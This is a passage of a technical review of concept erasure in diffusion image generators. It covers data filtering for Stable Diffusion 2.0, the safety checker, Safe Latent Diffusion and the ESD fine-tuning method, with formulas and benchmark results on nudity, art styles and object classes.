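# Efficient and robust concept erasure in diffusion models

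## What concept erasure is and the three demands made of it

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator, or the way it is run, so that it stops producing a chosen concept. A concept is anything that can be named in a prompt and shown in an image, such as parachutes, the style of Van Gogh, a particular actor, or nudity. The model should still be able to draw everything else it could before. Research on the problem grew quickly in 2023, some months after the release of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone could download.

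Concept erasure is needed because developers train diffusion models on captioned pictures from the web, far too many to check one by one. As *VisualErase* (2026) notes, the models can therefore reproduce copyrighted styles, recognisable people and explicit content.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion has three parts (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, which are vectors that represent its words. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. A denoiser generates the picture as a compressed grid of numbers called a latent, which takes less computation than working at full size. An autoencoder compresses pictures into latents and expands latents back into pictures.

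During training, the developers take a captioned picture, compress it, add a known amount of random noise and adjust the denoiser until it predicts that noise. The quantity they minimise is the squared error

‖n − ε(z_t, c)‖²,

where n is the noise they added, z_t the noisy latent at step t, c the embedding of the caption and ε the denoiser's prediction. Generation runs the other way. The process starts from pure noise. At each step the denoiser predicts the noise in the current latent, and the program removes some of it. After the last step the autoencoder expands what remains into a picture. No picture of a Van Gogh sits anywhere in the weights waiting for deletion. What the model has of Van Gogh is, for the most part, a tendency to predict noise differently when his name is in the prompt.

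The prompt reaches the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Each location in the unfinished picture supplies a vector Q, the query. Each word of the prompt supplies a key K and a value V, which the layer computes by multiplying the word's embedding by two weight matrices. The layer then calculates

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of the key vectors. In words: it compares the location's query with every word's key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and hands the location the correspondingly weighted mix of values. Many erasure methods edit the two matrices that produce the keys and values. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, call these layers "a gateway to the prompt". They also found that the denoiser's other layers help to give a car its features whether or not the word "car" appears in the prompt,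 so a concept has a life in the model apart from its name.

In the newer Flux models, the denoiser is a transformer that processes text and images in the same layers, with no separate cross-attention (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*). A method that rewrites cross-attention matrices therefore has no direct target in these models.

One more mechanism matters for everything that follows. Left alone, a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely, and classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's effect. At every step the denoiser makes two predictions, one with the prompt (c) and one with an empty prompt (∅), and the program combines them:

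guided prediction = ε(z_t, ∅) + α [ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅)].

The term in brackets is the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. When the scale α is 1, the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction. When α is 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the result is 7.5 times as far from the unprompted prediction as the ordinary prompted one is. Several erasure methods put a minus sign in front of the brackets, so that each step moves away from what the prompt describes.

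### What it means to erase a concept

Kim and Qi write the goal as SD(y_erase) ∉ {x_erase}. Given a prompt y_erase that contains the concept, the model must not output any picture x_erase that is typical of it. This definition doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. Some methods redirect the prompt to an anchor concept, a harmless concept related to the erased one. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, give the example of mapping "weapon" to "tool". Other methods push the picture away from the concept without specifying a replacement.

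Concept erasure resembles machine unlearning, and some researchers use the terms interchangeably, but Xie and colleagues distinguish them. Machine unlearning tries to undo the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a person demands the deletion of their data. Concept erasure has no such list of examples. Gandikota and colleagues point out that a model's concept of nudity, for instance, may come from a large and unknown part of the training set. Researchers therefore have to find the concept inside the model, and Xie and colleagues state explicitly that this assumes concepts are at least partly separable there. When two concepts share internal features, removing one is likely to harm the other.

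Kim and Qi sort erasure methods into three families. Fine-tuning methods train the model further until, for example, its noise prediction for "Van Gogh" matches the original model's prediction for "artist". Closed-form edits reach a similar match without training by solving an equation for the new weights, usually in the cross-attention matrices. Inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the guidance formula, the prompt's embedding or the prompt itself when generating an image.

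### Who wants it

Companies that publish model weights need erasure most. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter prompts and pictures, but once the weights are public, any user can delete the filter. For this reason, *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) calls concept unlearning, its term for erasure by changing the weights, the "primary technique of choice" for making open-weight image models safer. The paper reports that the model-sharing site Civitai uses a form of it in its online generator to prevent sexual images of children. It also cites numerous studies that expose the technique's weaknesses, so concept unlearning is probably popular at least as much because there are few alternatives as because it has worked well.

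In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs, the company behind the Flux models, describes several rounds of fine-tuning before release, aimed at "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model", chiefly sexual images of children and of real people who have not consented. The company does this before release because nobody can recall every copy of a model afterwards. An outside firm, Cinder, ran nearly 4,000 prompts across Black Forest Labs' models and competing ones, and Black Forest Labs reports that its fine-tuning removed 77 to 98 percent of the vulnerabilities in earlier versions. The tests did not cover users who train the released model further to bring the content back. This is a large omission for open weights, since modified open-weight models are the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report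 2025* (2025).

Artists have a different complaint, that models can imitate their styles. Gandikota and colleagues describe how users of Stable Diffusion discovered that prompts of the form "art in the style of [artist]" could mimic living artists and potentially devalue their work. Their experiments covered Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*, all of which Stable Diffusion reportedly imitated. Artists can disguise new work before posting it by making small changes to the pixels that mislead a model in training, but only someone who controls a model can erase a style it has already learned.

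People depicted without their consent are in the same position and have more at stake. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, July 2026) investigated the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and found that seven of the top nine image-editing models undressed a pictured person in response to a single plain prompt. Editing models take a photograph as well as text, so a defence that only checks for forbidden words misses the photograph.

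### The three demands

Xie and colleagues see an "urgent need" for techniques that selectively remove unwanted concepts, suppressing them "without retraining the model or degrading its general expressive capacity". This aim includes two demands, little retraining and no side effects. The third demand is robustness, meaning that the concept should stay gone when somebody tries to bring it back. Xie and colleagues list it later in their survey as an open problem. Kim and Qi do the same, arguing that attacks keep evolving and that the field needs defences that "generalize across different attack strategies". Weng and colleagues combine robustness with little retraining in the question that guides their benchmark, which asks how well erasure methods hold up across different kinds of input and whether their vulnerabilities can "be mitigated without retraining".

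Papers differ on what "without retraining" means. Everyone agrees that training a large model again from scratch on cleaned data costs too much. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) counts any method that avoids this expense as economical, including fine-tuning. Weng and colleagues hold their own method to a stricter standard, which allows no change to the weights. The stricter standard has practical appeal because fine-tuning takes time and careful choice of settings, as Kim and Qi note, and it can damage the model's other abilities. A publisher who receives requests from hundreds of artists would also have to pay for each run, unless the method can handle many names at once.

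Robustness covers a range of opponents, the mildest of whom is a user who describes the concept without naming it. An attacker can also search by computer for a prompt that revives the concept, and that prompt may look like gibberish. Weng and colleagues add two attacks that bypass ordinary language. The attacker either learns a new embedding from example pictures, or works backwards from a picture of the concept to a noisy latent and starts the generation there. They found that methods which looked strong against ordinary prompts largely failed against both attacks. Someone with the weights can also train the model further. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) proposes "erasure persistence", survival through later fine-tuning, as a requirement that existing work has neglected.

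How much each of these matters depends on who holds the weights. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has access to the denoiser's internals. Kim and Qi call attacks that need this access rare in practice and useful mainly as stress tests, which is fair for a commercial service that users reach through a web page but wrong for an open-weight model.

The demand for no side effects is hardest to meet for concepts close to the target. Xie and colleagues give the example of a developer who erases "English springer spaniel" and makes the model worse at generating dogs. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* reports that existing methods can preserve broad, everyday subjects, but that preserving closely related concepts, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama, remains unsolved.

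These demands conflict. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) describes a trade-off in which stronger edits remove the target more reliably but do more harm to other concepts, and *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* reports a similar trade-off between limiting side effects and resisting attacks. Xie and colleagues rate families of methods by judgement rather than measurement, and their ratings show the same pattern. They rate training a U-Net denoiser against attacks "high" for effectiveness but "low" for the model's remaining usefulness.

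Researchers disagree about what causes this conflict. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, blame a common type of edit that subtracts a concept's whole direction from the values in cross-attention, because that direction mixes features specific to the target with visual structure shared by related concepts. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* instead blames poorly chosen lists of what to remove and what to keep. If either explanation is right, at least some of the conflict comes from current methods, and better ones could reduce it. Some will remain, however, if related concepts really do share features inside the network.

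### How researchers measure success

Computing time is the simplest measure of efficiency but the least standardised. Authors report seconds or hours on a particular graphics processor, or the number of training steps; Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 steps with one example per step. Xie and colleagues list effectiveness, fidelity, robustness and locality as the four things evaluations usually quantify. They leave out efficiency, although they mention one benchmark, HUB, that includes it. A fair comparison also has to count recurring computation, because an inference-time method needs no training but repeats any extra computation it requires for every image.

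To find out whether a concept is gone, researchers generate pictures from N prompts and run an automatic classifier f over them:

(1/N) Σ 1[f(SD′(yᵢ)) = c_erase].

Here SD′ is the edited model, yᵢ is a prompt, and the bracket equals 1 when the classifier detects the erased concept. Both surveys call this fraction the "erasure success rate", a confusing name because a lower value means better erasure. When the prompts are attacks, it is called the attack success rate. That rate depends on the attack and on the classifier, which can miss a concept or detect one that isn't there. A rate of zero against existing attacks doesn't show that the model will resist new ones.

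A model that drew grey fog for every prompt would also score zero, so the test needs companions. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of features, and the researcher computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features for the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

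FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½).

Lower values are better. The CLIP score measures how well pictures still match their prompts. CLIP converts the picture and prompt into vectors, and the score rises as the angle between them shrinks. The third check is how accurately a classifier recognises concepts that were not meant to be erased, such as other objects, in the model's pictures after the erasure. Xie and colleagues call the result locality when those concepts are closely related to the target.

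Researchers commonly test erasure with a few standard sets of prompts. For nudity and other offensive content, most use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which contains 4,703 prompts written by real users. Many of these prompts contain no explicit term, which makes the set a better test than a list of explicit words. For general quality, researchers generate pictures from the captions in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, often using 30,000 captions at a time, and compute FID and CLIP score on the pictures. For objects, they often use Imagenette, ten easily distinguished classes from the larger ImageNet collection: churches, parachutes, golf balls, French horns, chain saws, cassette players, gas pumps, garbage trucks, a fish (the tench) and a dog breed (the English springer). The experimenter erases one class, generates pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a church",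 and records how accurately a classifier recognizes the erased class and the other nine. The same prompt yields a different picture from each random starting noise, so a single picture is weak evidence. Weng and colleagues, who use the ten classes of another collection, CIFAR-10, combine five wordings with 30 random starts for each class.

These choices make some methods look better than they are. A golf ball and a French horn have little in common, so a crude edit can remove one without affecting the other. COCO captions describe kitchens, buses and dogs on beaches, and almost never name a painter. Kim and Qi warn that erasing Van Gogh may alter how a model renders other Impressionists, but FID and CLIP score on COCO could stay almost the same despite such damage.

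## 2022: retraining on filtered data, output filters and steering

Before anyone edited a concept out of a trained image model, developers had three ways to keep unwanted images from users. They could filter the training data and retrain, check each image after generation, or steer generation away from unsafe content. By the end of 2022, people had tried all three on Stable Diffusion, so we can compare their effectiveness and drawbacks.

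### Filtering the training data

The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned web pictures, including those that LAION had marked as possibly unsafe. Stability AI released version 2.0 about three months later, in November 2022. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers filtered the data using LAION's detector of explicit pictures with a strict threshold of 0.1, which excludes even pictures that the detector scores as far more likely to be safe than unsafe. They then trained a new model from scratch for 550,000 steps on small pictures and 850,000 on larger ones, with 2,048 pictures in each step.

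The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended the decision as protection against child abuse. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote to users, in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content.)

It is unclear exactly how much computing time the retraining took. Gandikota and colleagues put it at 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor), but they cite the model card of version 1.4 for the number. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* also lists 150,000 hours, while the version 2 card lists 200,000, under a heading that still reads "Stable Diffusion v1". Both cards describe a cluster of 256 processors, so the training would have kept all of them running for three to five weeks.

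Version 2.0 still generated a lot of nudity. Gandikota and colleagues generated one picture for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted those in which the detector NudeNet found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 and version 2.0 produced 417, a fall of 48 percent. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) reported a less favourable comparison in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the paper that introduced I2P. They generated ten pictures per prompt and combined NudeNet, for which they counted only exposed genitalia, with Q16, a classifier that detects a wider range of offensive content. In I2P's sexual category, the share of flagged pictures fell only from 35 to 29 percent. Across all seven categories, which include violence and self-harm, it rose from 39 to 40 percent, which is unsurprising because the developers had filtered only for pornography.

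Filtering did better on a different test. Schramowski and colleagues prompted the models with "[country] body" for 50 countries, a phrase that could equally describe a health chart. Version 1.4 produced nudity 36 percent of the time overall and over 75 percent of the time for Japan. Version 2.0 produced it 12 percent of the time overall. The filter may therefore have reduced unrequested nudity more than nudity from prompts known to produce it. The detector probably missed some explicit pictures, which could explain some of the remaining nudity. Schramowski and colleagues also note that the text encoder's training data had not been filtered.

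Even with filtered training data, people who downloaded the model could still fine-tune explicit content back in, as Mostaque himself told critics. The Decoder reported that a group called Unstable Diffusion was already planning to raise money for unrestricted models.

The side effects were obvious within days. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users "had to work harder" to get good pictures of people. A strict threshold discards many harmless photographs of people along with the explicit ones. The company loosened the filter, fine-tuned version 2.0 on the larger dataset, and released the result as version 2.1 about two weeks after 2.0.

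Users were also angry that artists' names no longer worked in prompts, above all that of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter whose name they had added to many prompts. "They have nerfed the model," some complained, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022). Many assumed that Stability AI had deleted the artists' work. Mostaque denied it and blamed the new text encoder. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data had contained many artists and celebrities, while version 2.0 used a replacement trained on LAION's data, which contained few. If he was right, one of the most noticeable "erasures" of 2022 was unintended. Because the developers had changed the data and the encoder together, it was hard to separate their effects. Gandikota and colleagues point out that the expense of retraining also makes it difficult to trace a change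 in what a model can do to a particular change in its data.

OpenAI studied the side effects of filtering more carefully in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which describes how the company prepared the data for its 2022 image generator. Its researchers trained classifiers to recognise violent and sexual pictures. They started with a few hundred examples for each category, then asked people to label the cases that were hardest to classify. They set the thresholds so strictly that the filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, most of it harmless. They accepted this loss because developers can teach a model more later, whereas it is "much harder to make the model forget".

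To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, one of its earlier generators, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit and violent content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the full-data copy produced more men than women, and the filtered copy produced almost only men. This was probably because filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and that of "man" by only 6 percent. OpenAI suspected that filtering affected women more because the original data showed them in sexualised contexts more often and because the classifiers were biased.

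The repair was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. OpenAI explains it with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and counting each dog picture twice restores the balance. Real pictures don't fall into two neat groups, so the researchers trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each picture the weight

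w = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture).

A picture that the classifier assigns to the unfiltered set with probability 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the cats and dogs example, dogs make up half of the original data and a third of the filtered data, so the formula gives each dog picture a weight of 1.5 and each cat picture 0.75, the same two-to-one correction. The researchers kept this classifier weak because a powerful one might have learned to reproduce the filter. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1 percent of their original values. When the researchers fine-tuned a filtered model with the new weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the prompts that had exposed the problem.

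However, reweighting can only amplify what the filter leaves in the dataset, so it can't restore a kind of picture that the filter has removed entirely. It also doesn't make retraining less expensive. Filtering before the first training run adds little expense, but a developer who discovers a problem afterwards, or receives a removal request from an artist, has to train again. *All but One* (Hong, Lee and Woo) calls retraining for individual deletion requests "infeasible", and *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) still describes retraining as expensive and unpredictable, with a risk of new biases.

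### Checking the finished picture

An output filter takes very little compute compared with retraining. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter called the safety checker, which runs after the model has finished a picture. According to DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4*, a copy of the model card, the checker uses CLIP to compare the picture with a fixed list of unsafe concepts, each with its own hand-set threshold. If the match is too close, the user receives a black image. The developers kept the list secret to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

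The checker does not change the model, so it cannot damage the model's ability to draw other things, but it does withhold some harmless pictures. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports a large test with nouns such as "coucal" (a bird) and "soccer ball", in which the checker blacked out 4,620 pictures, or 1.76 percent, including harmless ones for "System Clock". Some sexual pictures still got through, and an earlier analysis by Rando and colleagues had found that the checker ignored violence and gore altogether. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of pictures that users made on Stable Diffusion's Discord server, also contained explicit images that neither the filter nor the server's moderators had caught.

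Later studies measured the checker's accuracy. For *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), two people labelled pictures from several versions of Stable Diffusion and kept the 1,992 on which they agreed, 295 of them unsafe. The checker classified 80.2 percent of them correctly. A filter that let everything through would have caught no unsafe pictures but scored 85.2 percent, because most of the pictures were safe, so accuracy alone is a poor way to judge a filter. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), the checker agreed with human labels on 59.0 percent of 400 pictures, against 89.2 percent for OpenAI's Moderation API, a newer commercial service. This comparison shows that better filters now exist. It doesn't show that the checker got worse after 2024, because the two studies used different pictures and perhaps different ideas of what is unsafe.

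A better filter would still not have solved the problem for open models, since anyone who holds the code can switch it off.

### Steering the generation

Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues published together with I2P, intervenes earlier, while the picture is taking shape. To the two texts of classifier-free guidance, the prompt c and the empty prompt ∅, it adds a third, s, which describes what the picture should not contain. By default s is a list of 20 terms that begins with "hate, harassment, violence, suffering". At each step the denoiser makes a prediction for this text too, and the program subtracts a safety term γ inside the brackets of the guidance formula:

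guided prediction = ε(z_t, ∅) + α [ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅) − γ],

γ = μ [ε(z_t, s) − ε(z_t, ∅)].

The bracket in the second line is the direction in which the unsafe text would pull the picture. The factor μ sets how much of it to subtract, separately for each number in the latent. Where ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, s) is below a threshold λ, the prompt is assumed to be pulling that part of the picture towards unsafe content, and μ grows with the size of the difference up to a cap of 1. Everywhere else μ is zero, so the ordinary guidance applies. (The published formula has "max" where the accompanying text describes a cap.)

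A warm-up period leaves the first steps uncorrected so that the overall composition can form. A momentum term strengthens the correction wherever it keeps pointing in the same direction. Schramowski and colleagues combined these settings into four strengths. On prompts that would otherwise produce nudity, the medium strength tended to add something like a bikini, and the stronger ones something closer to a dress.

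They tested each strength on I2P with ten pictures per prompt, and measured FID on 30,000 COCO captions:

| Setting | I2P pictures flagged as inappropriate | FID (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

The remaining 9 percent may be mostly false alarms, since Schramowski and colleagues estimate that their classifier wrongly flags about that share of pictures. In the sexual category, the maximum setting reduced version 1.4's rate from 35 to 6 percent, far below the 29 percent that Stability AI achieved by retraining. Applying the method to version 2.0 as well gave 5 percent, so the expensive filtering added very little when steering was also used.

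Users already knew a simpler method, the negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with a description of what to avoid. It reduced the flagged share to 18 percent, about the same as the medium setting. But it tends to change the whole picture, and users can then no longer use the negative prompt for other purposes, such as avoiding mangled hands.

It is less clear how much the steering harms ordinary pictures. FID rose with every increase in strength, and when Gandikota and colleagues repeated the measurement they got worse values, 18.71 for medium and 25.29 for maximum. Schramowski and colleagues argue that FID doesn't necessarily match what people like, and they asked paid raters to compare pictures made with and without the method. At each strength, about 63 percent of the judgements rated the steered picture as equal or better in quality. They conclude that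 people slightly prefer the steered pictures, but the 63 percent includes ties, and the other 37 percent of judgements favoured the original. The ratings are decent evidence that steering does little damage for everyday prompts, but they support a claim of no damage less strongly.

The method needs no training, but it makes three noise predictions at every step instead of two. An image that takes 50 steps therefore needs 150 predictions rather than 100. The denoiser does this 50% more work even when the image would have been inoffensive anyway.

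Without the extra term, the model will also generate whatever it did before. The method depends on the model having learned the concept, because the denoiser has to predict what unsafe content would look like before the program can subtract it. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such content from the training data. Later inference-time methods can be much more precise, but anyone who has the weights can still run the model without them.

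At the start of 2023, a company that wanted to publish a safer model could pay for another month of training on 256 processors or ship a safeguard that downloaders could leave out. Gandikota and colleagues designed Erased Stable Diffusion as a cheap way to change the weights themselves.

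## Early 2023: fine-tuning a concept out of the weights

In March 2023, Gandikota and colleagues released Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the name of the concept to erase. Two other fine-tuning methods appeared the same month. Concept Ablation trains the model to draw something harmless in place of the concept, and Forget-Me-Not weakens the denoiser's attention to the concept's name. Researchers still compare new methods with them. *Erased but Recoverable* uses ESD and Forget-Me-Not as examples of two of its three families of methods, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) includes ESD as a baseline even though it studies flow-matching models, a newer type of model related to diffusion models.

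### ESD: from an aim to a training target

Gandikota and colleagues began with the pictures that the edited model should produce. Write P\*(x) for the probability that the original model generates picture x, and P\*(c | x) for the probability, according to that model, that picture x shows concept c. The edited model should then follow

P(x) ∝ P\*(x) / P\*(c | x)^η,

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. Take η = 1 and let the concept be Van Gogh's style. For an obvious Van Gogh, P\*(c | x) might be 0.9, and dividing by 0.9 hardly changes the picture's probability. For a picture with P\*(c | x) = 0.01, dividing by 0.01 makes it a hundred times larger. Since all the probabilities must still add up to one, Van Goghs become 90 times rarer relative to such pictures. With η = 2 they become 8,100 times rarer.

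Nobody can calculate P\*(x) for Stable Diffusion. But a diffusion model does supply the gradient of the log probability, which is the direction of change that would make a noisy picture more probable the fastest. Bayes' rule gives P\*(c | x) = P\*(x | c) P\*(c) / P\*(x). Substituting this into the aim and taking the gradient of the logarithm removes P\*(c), which is the same for every picture, and leaves

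∇log P(x) = ∇log P\*(x) − η [∇log P\*(x | c) − ∇log P\*(x)].

By a result known as Tweedie's formula, each of these gradients equals a noise prediction multiplied by a factor that is the same for all of them. The gradients can therefore give way to predictions:

target = ε\*(z_t, ∅) − η [ε\*(z_t, c) − ε\*(z_t, ∅)].

The bracketed term is the same as in classifier-free guidance, but here it is subtracted. Gandikota and colleagues checked what it contains by amplifying it tenfold and passing it through the autoencoder. The resulting images showed recognisable features of the concepts they tried, including Van Gogh and garbage trucks.

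A real prediction consists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that for some noisy latent the original model predicts (0.2, 0.5) without a prompt and (0.6, 0.4) with the prompt "Van Gogh". The prompt's contribution is the difference, (0.4, −0.1). With η = 1 the target is

(0.2, 0.5) − (0.4, −0.1) = (−0.2, 0.6).

Training then adjusts the weights until the prompt "Van Gogh" produces (−0.2, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.4). With η = 3, the target would be further away, at (−1.0, 0.8).

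Classifier-free guidance amplifies the effect when someone uses the edited model. At a scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction was (0.2, 0.5) + 7.5 × (0.4, −0.1) = (3.2, −0.25). If the unprompted prediction has stayed the same, the edited model's is (0.2, 0.5) + 7.5 × (−0.4, 0.1) = (−2.8, 1.25). Guidance now pushes the picture away from Van Gogh as strongly as it used to push towards him. A negative prompt has much the same effect, but a user can leave it out.

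### Training without pictures

ESD trains one copy of the model and keeps another frozen to compute the training target. At each step, the trained copy receives the concept's name and turns random noise into a partly finished picture. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this picture twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt, and ESD combines the two predictions into the target. ESD then adjusts the trained copy to reduce the squared error between its prediction for the name and the target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 steps per concept, with one picture per step.

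This takes far less compute than retraining, but it still takes time because each of the 1,000 steps includes a partial generation. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured it at 106 minutes on a single A6000 graphics processor.

ESD's derivation covers every picture the model generates, but its loss trains only the prediction for the concept's own name, and there is no retain set to protect other prompts. Whether the model can still generate a church after ESD erases parachutes therefore depends on how far the changes happen to spread through shared weights. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize erasure methods in general for rarely specifying what the model should generate afterwards. Their method uses a formula like the one ESD started with, but applies it to every prompt and preserves the relative probabilities of harmless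 pictures.

### Which layers to train

ESD limits side effects mainly by restricting which layers are trained. Gandikota and colleagues offered two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains all the others (the "u" stands for unconditional).

Changing how the cross-attention layers respond to the embedding of "Van Gogh" mainly affects prompts that contain his name, though it can affect other prompts somewhat because the same matrices process every word. The remaining layers operate regardless of the prompt, so training them not to produce Van Gogh's brushwork suppresses it wherever it starts to appear.

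When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, aspects of his style also disappeared from pictures in the styles of other artists. ESD-x caused much less interference, so they recommended it for artists. They recommended ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. On the sexual prompts in I2P, a combination of two classifiers flagged 35 percent of the original model's pictures. At η = 3, ESD-x reduced this to 23 percent and ESD-u to 12 percent.

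Even ESD-x affects more than the exact wording it is trained to erase, because the text encoder gives phrases with related meanings related embeddings. Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", each in a separate model. They then prompted the models with "Eiffel Tower", a name not used in the fine-tuning. The original model drew the tower in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average, nearly half as many.

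A later comparison by George and colleagues casts doubt on how narrow ESD-x is. They tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a vision-language model to judge whether the pictures showed the right thing. After they erased a character such as Brad Pitt or Pikachu, pictures of related concepts were right 36 percent of the time with ESD-u and only 23 percent with ESD-x, although both versions had erased the targets almost equally well. For styles, the figures were 81 percent with ESD-u and 71 percent with ESD-x, but ESD-x had also erased the target styles more effectively.

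### How well ESD worked

Fine-tuning with ESD-u for under two hours reduced the number of nude pictures that NudeNet counted on the I2P prompts from 796 to 134, or by 83 percent. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took weeks of retraining, produced 417.

The comparison with Safe Latent Diffusion is closer. Gandikota and colleagues reported that ESD removed more nudity than Safe Latent Diffusion when they counted with NudeNet. But the combined classifiers flagged 16 percent of ESD-u's images for sexual prompts at η = 1 and 8 percent at η = 10, compared with 14 and 6 percent for Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium and maximum settings. Erasing the word "nudity" also reduced the flagged share for hate prompts from 40 to 25 percent, so the edit reached well beyond its target, though few people would object to this particular side effect.

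To see what the stronger settings cost, Gandikota and colleagues had each nudity-erased model draw 1,000 pictures of each Imagenette class and measured how often a classifier recognised the object:

| Strength η | Nudity erased | Fall in object accuracy | FID (original: 14.50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 13.68 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 17.27 |
| 10 | 92% | 34% | not reported |

Raising η from 1 to 10 would remove about 70 more of the original 796 pictures but make the damage to pictures of golf balls and gas pumps almost five times as large. *Obliviate* (2026) applies ESD's target to autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, and reports a similar trade-off. For one of them, EMU3-GEN, larger values of η improved erasure but made FID much worse.

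At η = 1, FID improved even though the model had become worse at drawing objects. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that this is because the real COCO photographs contain no nudity, so a model that draws less of it can match them more closely. The CLIP score barely changed, falling from 0.1592 to 0.1585. Judged by these two metrics alone, the erasure would seem to have had no side effects, or even to have improved the model.

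Erasing whole classes of objects did more damage. Gandikota and colleagues trained ten ESD-u models, each without one Imagenette class, and had every model draw 500 pictures of each class. These are some of the results, as the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the requested object:

| Erased class | Erased class: before | after | Other nine classes: before | after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
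| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 75.8% | 49.4% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% | 5.8% | 76.1% | 65.6% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 77.4% | 51.5% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 23.8% | 76.0% | 65.4% |
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 78.7% | 71.6% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% |

The loss of 15 points on the other classes is worse than it looks, because the Imagenette classes have so little in common. The model with French horns erased failed on about half of its pictures of the other classes. ESD also did not always erase a class completely. It removed the crosses from churches and the ribs from parachutes but left much of the rest.

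It did better at erasing artists' styles. Thirteen people looked at five real works by an artist plus one more picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Other genuine works by the artist averaged 3.85, works by a similar artist 3.16, and the original model's imitations 3.21. After erasure with ESD-x, the imitations scored 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for a negative prompt. When a different artist was the target, imitations still scored 2.92 with ESD-x, which is closer to the original 3.21 than the 2.50 and 2.44 of the two alternatives. The study was small, with thirteen raters and five target artists, but the gap in erasure is large. ESD-x may also have removed somewhat more than necessary, since 1.12 is far below the score for genuine work by a similar artist.

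To erase a single painting with ESD, Gandikota and colleagues added noise to the real picture instead of having the model generate a partly denoised image. Erasing *The Starry Night* left Van Gogh's general style nearly intact, but erasing many paintings at once altered other artworks that the model had memorised.

### Concept Ablation: a replacement instead of a push

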